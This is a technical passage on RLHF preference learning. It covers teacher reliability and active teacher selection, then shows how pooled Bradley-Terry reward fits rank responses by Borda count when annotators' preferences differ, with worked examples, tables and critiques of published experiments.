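If the learner instead knows that the two items differ by 1 but not which is better, the more reliable teacher is far more useful.

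| Teacher's β | Bits per answer: is the gap 1 or 3? | Bits per answer: is the gap 1 or −1? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 0.00002 | 0.999 |

Barnett and colleagues found the same pattern when the learner's belief about a gap is a normal distribution. A high β is best when the belief is centred on zero or very wide, and a lower β is best when it is narrow and lies mostly on one side of zero. In the second case, the learner is nearly certain of the order and has only the size of the gap left to learn.

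### How reliable is too reliable?

Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give a formula that lets us find the turning point. The information that one answer adds about a gap is

β² · p(1 − p),

where p is the probability that the teacher picks the better item. The first factor grows with reliability, but the second shrinks as the answer becomes predictable. Liu and colleagues proved from this that the teacher with the highest β is not necessarily the most informative. For a fixed gap, the information is greatest when β times the gap is 2.4, which means that the teacher picks the better item 92% of the time.

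| How often the teacher picks the better item | Information about the gap, relative to the best teacher |
|---|---|
| 60% | 9% |
| 70% | 34% |
| 84% | 84% |
| 92% | 100% |
| 99% | 48% |
| 99.9% | 11% |

Most annotators of language-model outputs are probably on the lower side of this peak. If all annotators are equally noisy, the typical agreement rate of 73% means that each picks the better response 84% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues measured agreement of roughly 85% among their most proficient annotators on the easiest comparisons, which corresponds to each being right 92% of the time. On most such questions, then, a more reliable annotator is better for learning the size of a gap as well as its direction.

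Changing the question is often better than changing the teacher. The information an answer gives about the weights w depends on β and the difference in features only through their product, so a teacher with β = 10 is as informative about one pair as a teacher with β = 1 is about a pair whose features differ ten times as much. If the team has enough pairs to choose from, it can stay with its most reliable teacher and ask about pairs whose features differ less. A less reliable teacher has an advantage only when the question is fixed, as it is for a learner that draws its questions at random.

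Liu and colleagues cite their theorem as a reason to include teachers from other fields, so that questions about law, for example, don't all go to lawyers. The formula supports using other teachers only for legal questions that lawyers hardly ever get wrong.

### The restaurant simulation

Barnett and colleagues tested their rule on a simulated task of learning restaurant preferences. Each restaurant had a cleanliness score and a spiciness score, both from 1 to 10, and either catered for vegans or did not. The true weights on these features lay between −10 and 10, and the learner began by treating every point on a grid of possible weights as equally likely. It could ask 21 teachers, with β values spaced evenly from 0 to 4. In each of 100 repetitions, it asked 100 questions about random pairs of restaurants.

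Selecting teachers by expected error clearly beat choosing at random, always choosing the highest β and always choosing β = 1. The versions that minimised mean squared error and log loss each did best on the measure they minimised.

The most informative β also fell during training. At first, the learner mostly has to learn which features people like and dislike, and a reliable teacher shows that fastest. After that, teachers who sometimes get a comparison wrong are more useful, because their answers help the learner estimate how strongly people like or dislike each feature.

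The scale of the rewards made this effect strong. With random weights and restaurants, the typical difference in reward between two restaurants is about 30. At that difference, even the teacher with β = 0.2, the lowest value above zero, makes a mistake only once in about 400 answers. Nearly all the teachers were therefore much too reliable for their answers to reveal the sizes of typical differences, a problem that seldom arises with real annotators.

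### Deciding whether to ask at all

The restaurant learner asks somebody at every step. But questions take time and money, and at some point a system should act on what it has learned. *Active Teacher Selection for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) combines asking and acting in a problem called a hidden utility bandit. As in an ordinary bandit problem, a player repeatedly chooses between the arms of a gambling machine, but the player never sees what each pull pays.

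The problem has three parts:

- items, each with a fixed utility that the learner can't observe;
- arms, each of which produces items with fixed probabilities that the learner doesn't know;
- teachers, each with a known β and a known price per answer.

At each step the learner either pulls an arm or asks a teacher. If it pulls an arm, it sees which item comes out and receives the item's utility, but doesn't see what that utility is. If it asks a teacher, it pays that teacher's fee and gets an answer about a random pair of items. The learner aims to maximise total utility minus fees, with later steps counting for less.

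In the paper's illustration, the arms are two vending machines. The learner gets an apple from one and a banana from the other, and asks an expert which fruit is better. The expert prefers apples, so the learner uses the first machine from then on.

Freedman and colleagues convert this problem into a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard way to describe planning when some facts are hidden. The hidden state is the items' utilities and the arms' probabilities, which never change. Each action is either pulling an arm or asking a teacher. The reward for pulling an arm is its expected utility, and the reward for asking a question is minus its price.

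Solving such a problem exactly is usually impractical, so the Active Teacher Selection (ATS) algorithm uses an approximate planner called POMCPOW. The planner represents the learner's belief as a weighted sample of possible states. It simulates sequences of actions up to a fixed depth and estimates what would follow by assuming the learner then keeps pulling the arm that looks best. This worked better than assuming the learner continues with random arms or random actions.

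ATS, unlike the restaurant learner, assigns no value to information for its own sake. A question is worth asking only if the answer could change which arm the learner pulls later and the expected improvement exceeds the cost of asking.

### The paper-recommendation experiment

In the first test, a system recommends conferences to a reader. The items are three categories of paper (application, benchmark and theory), and each category's utility is its relevance to the reader. The arms are three conferences with different mixtures of papers. The teachers are three professors with β values of 0, 0.01 and 50, none of whom charges a fee. Freedman and colleagues created 20 such problems and ran each algorithm 25 times on each problem, for 1,000 steps per run.

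The experiments compared ATS with a simpler method that explores at random for the first 50, 100 or 200 steps and then keeps recommending the conference that looks best. Both methods found the most relevant conference and recommended it roughly two-thirds of the time, about twice as often as a random choice would. ATS earned the most reward because it asked few questions, even at the start. It also ended with the most accurate estimates of the utilities.

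The researchers also tried a version of ATS that could decide when to ask but asked a random professor each time. It usually failed to identify the best conference and recommended all three about equally often. They take this as evidence for choosing the teacher, since standard RLHF doesn't choose its teachers either.

The answers contained enough information to learn from, so the failure must have another cause. A randomly chosen professor is the careful one a third of the time, so the more relevant category is still preferred in two-thirds of the comparisons. About eight answers per pair would then give the correct order with 84% confidence, and the learner had 1,000 steps. The planner probably made poor use of the answers from random teachers, so the experiment is weaker evidence of how much a learner that handled those answers well could learn from them.

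### Where the sizes came from

Freedman and colleagues use an example to show why the learner might ask the professor with β = 0.01. Application papers have a relevance of 8, benchmark papers 5 and theory papers 1. The best conference to recommend has 80% application papers and 20% theory papers, for an average relevance of 6.6. If application papers had a relevance of only 6, its average would be 5.0 and another conference would be better. The professor with β = 50 ranks application papers above benchmark papers in both cases, so the learner can't use that answer to decide which conference to recommend. Freedman and colleagues explain that the noisier professor's mistakes reveal how large the gap in relevance is between the two kinds of paper.

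The numbers don't support this explanation. The gap between application and benchmark papers is 3 in the first case and 1 in the second, so the professor with β = 0.01 would choose the application paper 50.75% of the time in the first case and 50.25% in the second. The learner would need about 40,000 answers to separate these rates by two standard errors, and would still draw the wrong conclusion about one time in six, but each run lasted only 1,000 steps. If the professor had β = 1, the learner could tell the two cases apart equally well from about nine answers.

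With β this small, tiny departures from the model also matter. If the professor had a bias of half a percentage point towards whichever paper came first, the learner would mistake it for a gap of 2.

ATS must therefore have learned the sizes from other information, and the paper's appendix and description of its experiments suggest two sources. The procedure for recovering utilities assumes that the lowest and highest possible values are known, and the proof that it converges relies on them. The experiments also restrict utilities to a grid of discrete values.

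These restrictions can largely determine the learned values. The paper doesn't state how fine the grid is, but suppose that relevance is a whole number from 0 to 10 and that all values are equally likely at first. Once the careful professor has ranked the three categories, 165 combinations remain, excluding ties. Their averages are 8, 5 and 2, close to the example's true values of 8, 5 and 1. A language model's reward model has no such known range or grid, so this way of learning the sizes of rewards wouldn't work there.

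The comparison of accuracy may also make ATS look better than it is. The simpler method estimates a gap by dividing the log odds of one professor's answers by β, and it relies on the professor with β = 0.01. After 200 steps it has about 11 of this professor's answers on each pair, so the sampling error in the log odds is about 0.6. Dividing by β turns this into an error of about 60 in the estimated gap. Errors that large are hard to reconcile with the method's success in finding the best conference, so the program may have limited them in a way the printed algorithm omits.

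### What a question costs

Freedman and colleagues set fees of 1, 2 and 3 units for questioning the three professors, then multiplied all the fees by a common factor. As the fees rose, ATS asked fewer questions and took longer to find the best conference, but its overall performance fell only slightly.

In their second experiment, the vaccine trial, the teachers are three kinds of COVID-19 test. The items are symptoms, with a utility of 8 for none, 3 for a cough and 0.5 for a fever. The arms are two vaccines and no vaccine.

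| Test | β | Price | Fee in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom survey | 0.36 | $1.20 | 0.006 |
| Antigen test | 1.32 | $42 | 0.21 |
| PCR test | 2.54 | $62 | 0.31 |

(The paper gives the conversion from dollars as 0.05, but the fees match 0.005.) The average utility was 7.5 for vaccine A, 5.75 for vaccine B and 5.0 for no vaccine. Over 25 runs of 1,000 steps, ATS found the better vaccine and used it increasingly often. But a baseline that assigned the three options at random and never tested anybody earned about as much as ATS, or slightly more. The baseline didn't learn which vaccine was better, which was the purpose of the trial.

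Freedman and colleagues attribute the baseline's high earnings to the expense of reliable tests, but the fees are a small part of that expense. The learner can do only one thing per step, so each test uses up a turn in which a random option would have earned about 6.1 on average. The fee for even a PCR test is only 0.31. Knowing the best vaccine adds 7.5 − 6.1 = 1.4 per step. With the paper's discount factor of 0.99 for the recommendation task, all future steps together count as much as 100 present ones, so this knowledge is worth about 140 in total. About 22 PCR tests would cancel that gain. In a real trial, testing one patient needn't stop anyone from vaccinating another, so the simulation overstates how much reward the learner loses by asking.

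The vaccine example also shows that a cheap teacher can be the most informative one. A patient with no symptoms has a utility 7.5 higher than one with a fever. The survey would order the two correctly 94% of the time, close to the 92% accuracy at which answers give the most information about the size of a gap. A PCR test would cost about 50 times as much, and because it would practically never get the order wrong, its answers would show only which utility is higher.

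A team that pays its annotators different rates should compare them by information per dollar. On very close pairs, information grows with the square of β, so one answer from a teacher with β = 2 gives as much information as four from a teacher with β = 1, and the team should be willing to pay the first teacher up to four times as much per answer. That ratio falls to about two at a gap of 1 and about a fifth at a gap of 3.

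### Choosing the question and the teacher together

Barnett et al. and Freedman et al. choose questions at random. Liu et al. choose the question and the teacher together, and give each teacher a separate β for each topic. Their algorithm keeps an information matrix, which records how precisely the answers so far determine the reward weights in each direction. It then looks for the question and teacher that would most increase the matrix's determinant, which shrinks the region of weights that are still plausible. Statisticians call this a D-optimal design.

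A simulation with five weights, 20 teachers and 10,000 possible questions compared the full algorithm, which chooses both the teacher and the question, with versions that chose only one and picked the other at random. Each version collected 1,000 answers.

| What the algorithm chose | Average error in the weights |
|---|---|
| Questions and teachers | 1.25 |
| Questions only | 1.48 |
| Teachers only | 2.16 |
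| Neither | 3.30 |

Choosing only the questions removed 55% of the error, and choosing only the teachers removed 34%, even though the teachers' β values ranged from 0 to 2. Choosing questions is usually the better place to start because it doesn't require knowing how reliable each teacher is.

Other simulations also found large gains from choosing questions. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) ranked 100 items by repeatedly pairing items that each had a nearly even chance of winning. This method needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, while an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit to random pairs needed more than 17,500 to do better. The method relies on comparing the same items many times, which is rare in language-model datasets.

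### A test on language-model data

Liu and colleagues also tried their algorithm on PRISM's scores for chatbot replies. They turned the scores into 42,306 comparisons and sorted the annotators into 14 groups and the questions into 22 topics. They estimated a β for each group on each topic, then used the algorithm to choose 5,000 answers for training a reward model. The reward was a weighted sum of 3,072 features from the language model Gemma-7b.

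To test the reward model, they used it to choose the best of two to four replies and recorded the average score people had given the chosen reply. The algorithm chose in batches of 50 or 100.

| What the algorithm chose | Batches of 50 | Batches of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and teachers | 69.7 | 69.8 |
| Teachers only | 69.3 | 69.1 |
| Neither | 68.7 | 69.3 |
| Questions only | 68.4 | 68.4 |

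The full algorithm did significantly better than each alternative, in the statistical sense, but it beat random choice by only 0.5 to 1 point on a 100-point scale. Choosing only the questions did worse than random choice, whereas in the simulation it did better, so the simulation is a poor guide to how much each part would help in practice.

The experiment also couldn't fully test the choice of teacher, because each person in PRISM scored replies to their own prompts, so no two people answered the same question. To fix the scale of β, Liu and colleagues set β to 1 for all 14 groups on one topic, though setting it for one group would have been enough. Setting it for all of them assumes the groups are equally reliable on that topic, which restores part of the assumption the method is meant to drop.

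### What selection takes for granted

A learner that infers the size of a gap from mistakes relies on the exact shape of the logistic curve. As in a pooled fit, random answers cap the gaps it can infer. If a teacher with β = 1 answers at random 5% of the time, the learner infers a gap of 0.94 when the true gap is 1, but only 3.7 when the true gap is 10.

The learner also needs to know each teacher's β. If a teacher's β is set to 1 when the true value is 0.5, the learner estimates every gap at half its true size. Liu and colleagues added random errors of up to 3 to true β values between 0 and 2, and their algorithm's performance remained stable. But the errors were all positive, and they affected only the choice of questions and teachers. Using wrong values to fit the reward would do more damage.

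Teachers who want different things cause a similar problem, because all three methods assume one shared reward. If a minority prefers B to A, the learner treats their answers as mistakes and concludes that A is only slightly better. It may also seek out these teachers, because their supposed mistakes look informative. Barnett and colleagues leave teachers with different rewards to future work, and Freedman and colleagues consider them out of scope.

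Another limit of the hidden utility bandit is that its state space grows very quickly. Suppose again that each item can have 11 utility values and that each arm's probabilities change in steps of 0.1. Three items and three arms then have about 380 million possible states. With 100 items, the utilities alone have about 10^104 combinations. Freedman and colleagues point out that the learner wouldn't need to know β if it were part of the hidden state, but this would make the state space even larger. In the final version of the paper, they describe both applications as proofs of concept.

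### What a language-model project would need

A neural reward model doesn't have a belief over all possible rewards, so the team needs another way to measure its uncertainty. Liu and colleagues suggest measuring how much the predicted gap between two responses would change if each of the network's weights were changed slightly, and using these slopes in place of the features. For a network with a billion weights, the full information matrix would have 10^18 entries, so the team would have to restrict the calculation to the last layer or to a small set of added weights. In their survey of the statistics of RLHF, Liu and colleagues note that researchers haven't fully studied how good such approximations are for deep networks.

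Annotators also work in parallel, so a system can't wait for each answer before it chooses the next question. Choosing questions in batches largely solves this problem. In the five-weight simulation by Liu and colleagues, choosing 50 at a time instead of one raised the average error only from 1.25 to 1.29 and cut the computing time from about 1,000 seconds to 28.

The algorithm must also keep updating its reliability estimates. If it stops asking a teacher because of an inaccurate early estimate, it never collects the answers that could correct that estimate. Assigning a small share of questions at random prevents this and provides the overlap between teachers needed to estimate β.

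A team that selects its teachers can't safely go back to a pooled fit. Active selection sends some kinds of question mostly to careful teachers and others mostly to careless ones, and this uneven assignment can reverse the order of two items when the fit ignores β. Anyone who reuses the data later needs to know who answered each question and include that teacher's β in the reward fit.

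## What a pooled fit learns when teachers want different things

So far, all the teachers have shared one reward, so every disagreement has been somebody's mistake. Now suppose that each teacher t has a personal reward, r(t, i), and that all the teachers are equally reliable, with β = 1. If each question goes to a random teacher, the pooled chance of choosing i over j is the average of σ(r(t, i) − r(t, j)) over the teachers. These averaged probabilities usually don't fit a Bradley-Terry model, even though each teacher follows one exactly.

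### Why no single reward fits

An example from Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, has two equally large groups and three responses.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for group 1 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Reward for group 2 | 3 | 9 | 2 |
| Average utility | 4.5 | 5 | 2 |

The crowd picks A over B 49.8% of the time, B over C 63.4% and A over C 85.7%. A Bradley-Terry model can match these rates exactly only if the first two log odds add up to the third, but −0.01 and 0.55 add up to 0.54, and the third is 1.79. If all three pairs come up equally often, the best fit assigns rewards of 1.24 to A, 0.92 to B and 0 to C, and each of its three predicted rates is off by eight percentage points.

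Shirali and colleagues prove the general point with cycles of answers. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the cycle "A over B, B over C, C over A" is exactly as likely as its reverse, because each response wins once in both. In the example, the first cycle has a probability of 4.5% and the reverse 15.7%, so no single set of scores can produce both probabilities.

How much this matters depends on how far apart the teachers are. In the example Shirali and colleagues use in their proof, one group values three responses at 1, 2 and 3, and the other values them at 1, 2 and 4. The log odds for the two neighbouring pairs add up to 2.42, while the log odds for the outer pair are 2.40. A single reward would make these equal, but a team would need about 150,000 answers on each pair to detect the difference. At the other extreme, a third of the teachers might rank the responses A, B, C, a third B, C, A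 and a third C, A, B. Two-thirds of the teachers then prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C and two-thirds C to A. The pooled fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts 50% for every pair.

### The fit ranks by Borda count

A pooled fit returns a score for each alternative even when no set of scores can reproduce the teachers' answers. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the fit gives alternative i a higher score than alternative j exactly when i has the higher Borda count. An alternative's Borda count is the average probability that teachers choose it over the other alternatives in the data. It is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed an equivalent voting rule in the 18th century.

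The proof takes three steps. With unlimited answers and every pair compared equally often, the fit minimises

L(r) = − Σ P(i over j) · log σ(r(i) − r(j)),

with one term for each ordered pair and P(i over j) standing for the crowd's share.

1. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each score is zero. For r(i), this means Σ [σ(r(i) − r(j)) − P(i over j)] = 0, where the sum runs over the other alternatives j.
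2. So the fitted model's average win rate for i equals the actual one, which is i's Borda count.
3. Add an imaginary comparison of each alternative with itself, which it wins half the time. This changes every total by the same amount. The model's average win rate for any alternative with score s is now f(s), the average of σ(s − r(j)) over all the alternatives. The logistic function increases, so f does too, and a higher Borda count requires a higher score.

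The proof holds whether people disagree because they have different tastes, answer carelessly or follow different labelling instructions. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the answer but is missing from the reward model's input. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* traces the equality in the second step to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments. Shirali and colleagues showed that DPO follows the same rule. The higher a response's Borda count, the more DPO raises its probability relative to the reference policy.

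Real projects meet the theorem's conditions only roughly. Each pair must come up equally often, although the survey's version also covers pairs whose two responses are drawn independently from the same distribution, whatever it is. In that version, opponents that appear more often count for more. The number of answers must also be unlimited. Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on large scores to keep them finite when one alternative wins every comparison, and this penalty doesn't change the order by Borda count.

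The reward must also be unrestricted, so that each response can have any score. A neural network uses the same weights to score every response, so the fitted reward can contradict even a unanimous preference. Suppose everyone ranks a 1,000-word answer first, a 100-word answer second and a 190-word answer last. If the reward can only be a multiple of length, the best fit has a positive weight on length and ranks 190 words above 100. The survey reports proofs that such failures exist for linear rewards in general and for some richer classes. They can't happen with an unrestricted reward, because a response that everyone prefers to another also has the higher Borda count.

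Some teams take a majority vote on each pair of responses before fitting the reward. According to the survey, this changes the rule to Copeland's, which ranks responses by how many of these votes they win.

### The student-aid example

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. The company asks its customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a federal aid programme for students from poor families. Most customers are well off and would rather read something else.

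To put numbers on this, suppose that 80% of users prefer an answer without the grant information by a gap of 1, and that 20% need the information and prefer it by a gap of 10. Including it raises average utility by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2. But it wins only

0.8 · σ(−1) + 0.2 · σ(10) = 41.5%

of the comparisons. The fit therefore puts the answer without the information 0.34 ahead. If the reference policy gives both answers equally often, training with λ = 0.1 leaves the information in 3% of answers.

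Stronger need among the minority hardly changes this.

| Gap for the 20% who need the information | Gain in average utility | Share of comparisons it wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.6 | 36.1% |
| 4 | 0 | 41.2% |
| 10 | 1.2 | 41.5% |
| 100 | 19.2 | 41.5% |

A teacher can choose an answer at most 100% of the time, so once the gap reaches about 4, a stronger need adds almost nothing. How weakly the majority prefers its answer has more effect. If the majority's gap were 0.5, they would pick the grant answer by mistake 38% of the time, and it would win 50.2% of comparisons overall. If they made no mistakes, as Siththaranjan and colleagues assume in their formal model, it would win only 20%.

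Borda count can rank alternatives differently from average utility even when, in every pair, most people prefer the one with higher average utility. In a second example by Siththaranjan and colleagues, nobody makes mistakes when comparing. A is worth 10 to 60% of people and 0 to the other 40%, B is worth 3 to 90% and 1 to the rest, and C is worth 2 to everybody. Average utility is 6 for A, 2.8 for B and 2 for C. A beats each of the others by 60 to 40, and B beats C by 90 to 10. The Borda counts are 60% for A, 65% for B and 25% for C, so B comes first because it beats C by so much. Taking a majority vote on each pair before fitting would have put A first here.

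### The summary nobody asked for

Borda count tends to favour compromises. Shirali and colleagues illustrate this with three equally large groups who judge summaries of different lengths.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Group 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Group 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average utility, and only one group likes it best, by a gap of 1. It still has the highest Borda count because groups 1 and 3 prefer it to the short summary, and groups 2 and 3 prefer it to the long one.

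But the margin is tiny. With β = 1, the medium summary wins 50.3% of its comparisons with either rival, so the fitted gap is 0.013. Starting from equal probabilities, training with λ = 1 would produce medium summaries 33.6% of the time and each of the others 33.2%. Training on average utility would produce medium summaries 26% of the time and each of the others 37%. At this setting, the larger problem is that the policy learns almost nothing about what people want. But a system that generates several summaries and returns the highest-scoring one would pick the medium one every time.

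The Bradley-Terry model also fits these answers perfectly, because short and long tie, and medium beats both by the same amount. So the fact that a reward model predicts the crowd's choices exactly is not evidence that the crowd shares a reward.

### The ranking depends on what else was compared

In the first example, group 1 has rewards of 6 for A and 1 for B, and group 2 has 3 for A and 9 for B. When teachers compare only A and B, they choose B 50.2% of the time, and B also has the higher average utility. Adding C, which is no group's favourite, puts A first, with Borda counts of 68% for A and 57% for B, even though no teacher's preference between A and B has changed. A moves ahead because it does well against C in both groups, while group 1 slightly prefers C to B.

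C can change the order of A and B even when it is rare. Shirali and colleagues show that if both groups value C at 4, raising its share of the sampled responses from 2% to 4% moves A ahead of B. The order is easy to reverse because A and B were almost tied, but even unlimited data wouldn't prevent the reversal.

Shirali and colleagues tested how often real opinions allow such reversals, using 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys. They grouped respondents by political leaning and estimated each group's reward for each answer from how often the group chose it. They then checked whether sampling some pairs of answers more often than others could change the Borda ranking that equal sampling gives. It could for 306 questions (20%), and for 136 of those the top answer changed. In half of the 306 cases, shifting less than 23% of the sampling weight between answers was enough to change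 the ranking.

In one survey question, 5,101 people were asked how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. With equal sampling, "not too likely" had the highest Borda count, although each group ranked it only second or third. "Not at all likely" had the highest average reward. Shifting a fifth of the sampling weight changed the Borda winner.

The 20% is the share of questions on which some choice of pairs would change the order. It doesn't measure how often an ordinary dataset would give the wrong order. The comparisons were simulated, and the method treats differences of opinion within a political group as noise. Shirali and colleagues add that Borda count and average reward agreed on most questions, possibly because the groups often answered alike.

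For language models, the other alternatives are the responses the generating model happened to produce. If a team collects a second round of comparisons with a newer model, the order of two old responses' scores can reverse because they are now compared with different responses.

This also gives a team a way to check the pooled fit without knowing who answered. If teachers share one reward and every pair gets the same mixture of teachers, changing the sampling cannot reverse the order of two responses. The team can refit the reward with more weight on some kinds of response. If well-sampled responses switch order by more than chance would explain, the likely causes are different tastes, uneven assignment of teachers, reliability that varies by question, or a reward model too simple for the data.

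### Near-duplicates

A language model often writes the same answer many times in slightly different words, which has the same effect as giving that answer more weight in the sampling. Suppose people compare three descriptions of Paris, one about its romance, one about its art and one about its food, and always choose the one they prefer. 70% of them rank romance first, then art, then food, and the other 30% rank art first, then food, then romance.

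| | One food description | Two near-identical food descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Romance | 70% | 70% |
| Art | 65% | 77% |
| Food | 15% | 27% each |

Adding the second food description puts art first, even though 70% of people still prefer romance to art. Everyone prefers art to food, so each extra food description adds another comparison that art always wins. Adding a second art description instead would have lowered art's average win rate to 60%.

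Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, proved that adding a new response can substantially change the scores the standard fit produces, however similar that response is to an existing one. In their experiment, a language model wrote answers to the prompt "Describe Paris" and played three types of annotator who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. A neural reward model scored romance highest when trained on the original comparisons, but scored art highest when trained on a dataset with added near-duplicates.

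Their remedy is to weight each response by the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other response in the data. Two near-copies then split roughly the weight that one would have alone. In the table's example, giving each food description half weight puts romance back in first place. In the experiment, adding the duplicates left the weighted scores for the three topics about the same.

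The weights depend on how a team measures distance between texts and on what it counts as a possible response. Procaccia and colleagues used an OpenAI model to turn the texts into vectors and treated the unit cube in that vector space as the set of possible responses. They note that their experiment doesn't show how common the problem is, since an ordinary set of descriptions might not divide so sharply by topic.

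### Why teachers gain by misreporting

Borda count has long been known to reward tactical voting, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that preference training inherits this weakness. With two food descriptions in the data, art leads romance by 77% to 70%. People who prefer romance already choose it every time, so they can't improve its result, but they can lower art's by claiming to prefer food to art. If just over 10% of all teachers do this, or about one in seven of those who want romance to win, art falls below 70% and romance comes first.

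The lie is hard to detect in pooled data, where it looks like a sincere preference for food. Few people need to tell it if a small group supplies most of the data. At one stage, roughly 20 people supplied about 80% of the data for the assistant that Bai and colleagues trained, so three typical members of that group would have given more than 10% of the answers.

Exaggerating can also help the people who care least. In the student-aid example, the well-off majority sometimes choose the grant answer because they hardly mind it. If they never chose it, its share would fall from 41.5% to 20%. The students who need the information can't offset this by exaggerating too, because they already choose the grant answer almost every time.

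To lie effectively, teachers need some idea of what others will answer and a reason to care about the result. Hired annotators judging random pairs may have neither, but an organised group of users could have both. Changing the voting rule wouldn't remove the incentive altogether. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that with three or more possible winners and no limits on what people may prefer, every rule that picks a winner without using chance can reward lying, unless one person always decides the winner.

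### What happened with two goals in real data

The examples so far use invented rewards, but Siththaranjan and colleagues also studied real comparisons collected by Bai and colleagues. In one set, teachers chose the more helpful response, and in the other they chose the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on each set and a third on both together, without labels showing which goal applied to each comparison. They then tested whether the models scored harmful responses above safe ones on jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into answering a harmful request.

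| Training data | Scores the harmful response higher | Agrees with people about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model kept most of its accuracy on helpfulness but still preferred the harmful response on a quarter of the jailbreak prompts. Siththaranjan and colleagues attribute this to pooling two goals that conflict on exactly these prompts. The experiment tests the Borda theorem only indirectly, because the two goals were mostly applied to different pairs and the model had to generalise from both to the jailbreaks. The researchers tested the theorem directly on simulated choices, where the learned scores closely followed Borda count. Alternatives were numbered from 0 to 1, and each one's number was its average value to the crowd. Those above 0.8 were worth twice their number to half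 the crowd and nothing to the other half. The alternative at 1 had the highest average value but about the same Borda count as the one at 0.45.

Pooling did less damage in a test by Shirali and colleagues. They kept the same prompts and responses but replaced the human labels with simulated choices from three types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length texts respectively. A reward model fitted to the pooled choices ranked 89.6% of test pairs correctly by average utility. Fitting the model to labels on which all three types agreed raised this to 93.9%. With DPO the figures were 67.4% and 71.7%, so the training method made far more difference than the pooling.

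### When Borda count and average utility agree

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that average reward and Borda count rank alternatives in the same order if hidden differences between people act like identical noise on every alternative. Each person's reward for an alternative can be written as the average over all people plus a personal deviation. The deviations must be independent across alternatives, follow the same distribution for each, and meet a technical condition that normal and uniform distributions satisfy. An alternative with a higher average is then preferred to one with a lower average more than half the time and does at least as well against any other alternative, so its Borda count is higher too.

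Sun and colleagues needed the differences between deviations to follow a logistic distribution for the pooled answers to obey the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Here the shape of the distribution hardly matters, but the result guarantees only the order, not the size of the gaps.

Small, unrelated differences in taste may come close to meeting the condition, but differences between camps of teachers don't. In the student-aid example, the deviations are large for the grant information, and there is no reason for them to be equally large for the alternatives. In the summary example, a person who values long summaries more than average reliably values short ones less than average.

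Agreement is also likely when no teacher's preferences are strong compared with their noise. The logistic function is almost a straight line near zero, σ(z) ≈ 1/2 + z/4, so averaging the teachers' probabilities is nearly the same as averaging their rewards. The table uses the rewards from the two earlier examples but changes every teacher's β. By average utility, the grant information should win more than half its comparisons and the medium summary fewer than half.

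| β of every teacher | Grant information wins | Medium summary wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 53.6% | 48.5% |
| 0.5 | 50.1% | 47.6% |
| 1 | 41.5% | 50.3% |
| 3 | 23.8% | 63.5% |
| No mistakes | 20.0% | 66.7% |

Both orders are right at the low values of β and wrong when β is 1 or more. More reliable teachers help when everyone wants the same thing, but here they make the result worse, because mistakes are the only sign in the pooled data that a preference is mild. So better training for annotators can't fix a conflict of values, and it can make a pooled fit serve a minority worse. Hiring careless annotators isn't a good alternative, because it would take many more of their answers to show any difference at all.

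### The case for damping strong preferences

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that if people make no mistakes, an alternative's Borda count is its average percentile across their individual rankings. This average doesn't reflect how strongly people feel, since a person's favourite gets the top percentile whether they love it or only slightly prefer it to the rest.

Ignoring how strongly people feel can be a useful safeguard. Suppose that 80% of users mildly dislike answers that promote a conspiracy theory, with a gap of 1, and 20% badly want them, with a gap of 10. These are the numbers from the student-aid example, so average utility favours the conspiracy theory by 1.2, but the pooled fit rejects it. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Since the two examples produce identical comparisons, a team has to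 decide from the content which strong preferences deserve extra weight, and it can't learn from anonymous answers how strong those preferences are.

There is also a fairness argument for the compromises that Borda count favours. The medium summary gives every group a reward of 1, while the long one gives one group 4 and the other two nothing. Someone who cares most about the worst-off group would choose the medium summary despite its lower average. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* makes the same point with a response worth 2 to everyone and another worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. Their averages are equal, but an egalitarian would choose the first.

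Shirali and colleagues object that comparisons don't determine the zero point of anyone's reward. Adding 5 to every reward in group 1 would leave its choices unchanged but could change which group counts as worst off. They prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of people's rewards gives an order that doesn't depend on these zero points, and they take the plain average as the natural choice. But the average still depends on the unit of each person's reward. If some teachers choose more carefully than others, and so have a higher β, a fit that sets every β to 1 gives them larger differences in reward, as if their preferences were stronger.

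The survey describes the Borda winner as a response that no group strongly objects to, but this holds only if the data contain enough alternatives. Suppose 90% of people slightly prefer answer A to answer B, and 10% find A offensive. If these are the only two answers, a pooled fit favours A. With more answers, suppose the majority rank A just above B, while the minority rank B first and A last. If nobody makes mistakes, A and B have equal Borda counts when there are ten answers, and B's count is higher when there are eleven or more. The minority's objection counts for more only because the team happened to sample more answers that the minority rank between the two.

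## How far the trained policy can fall short of what people want on average

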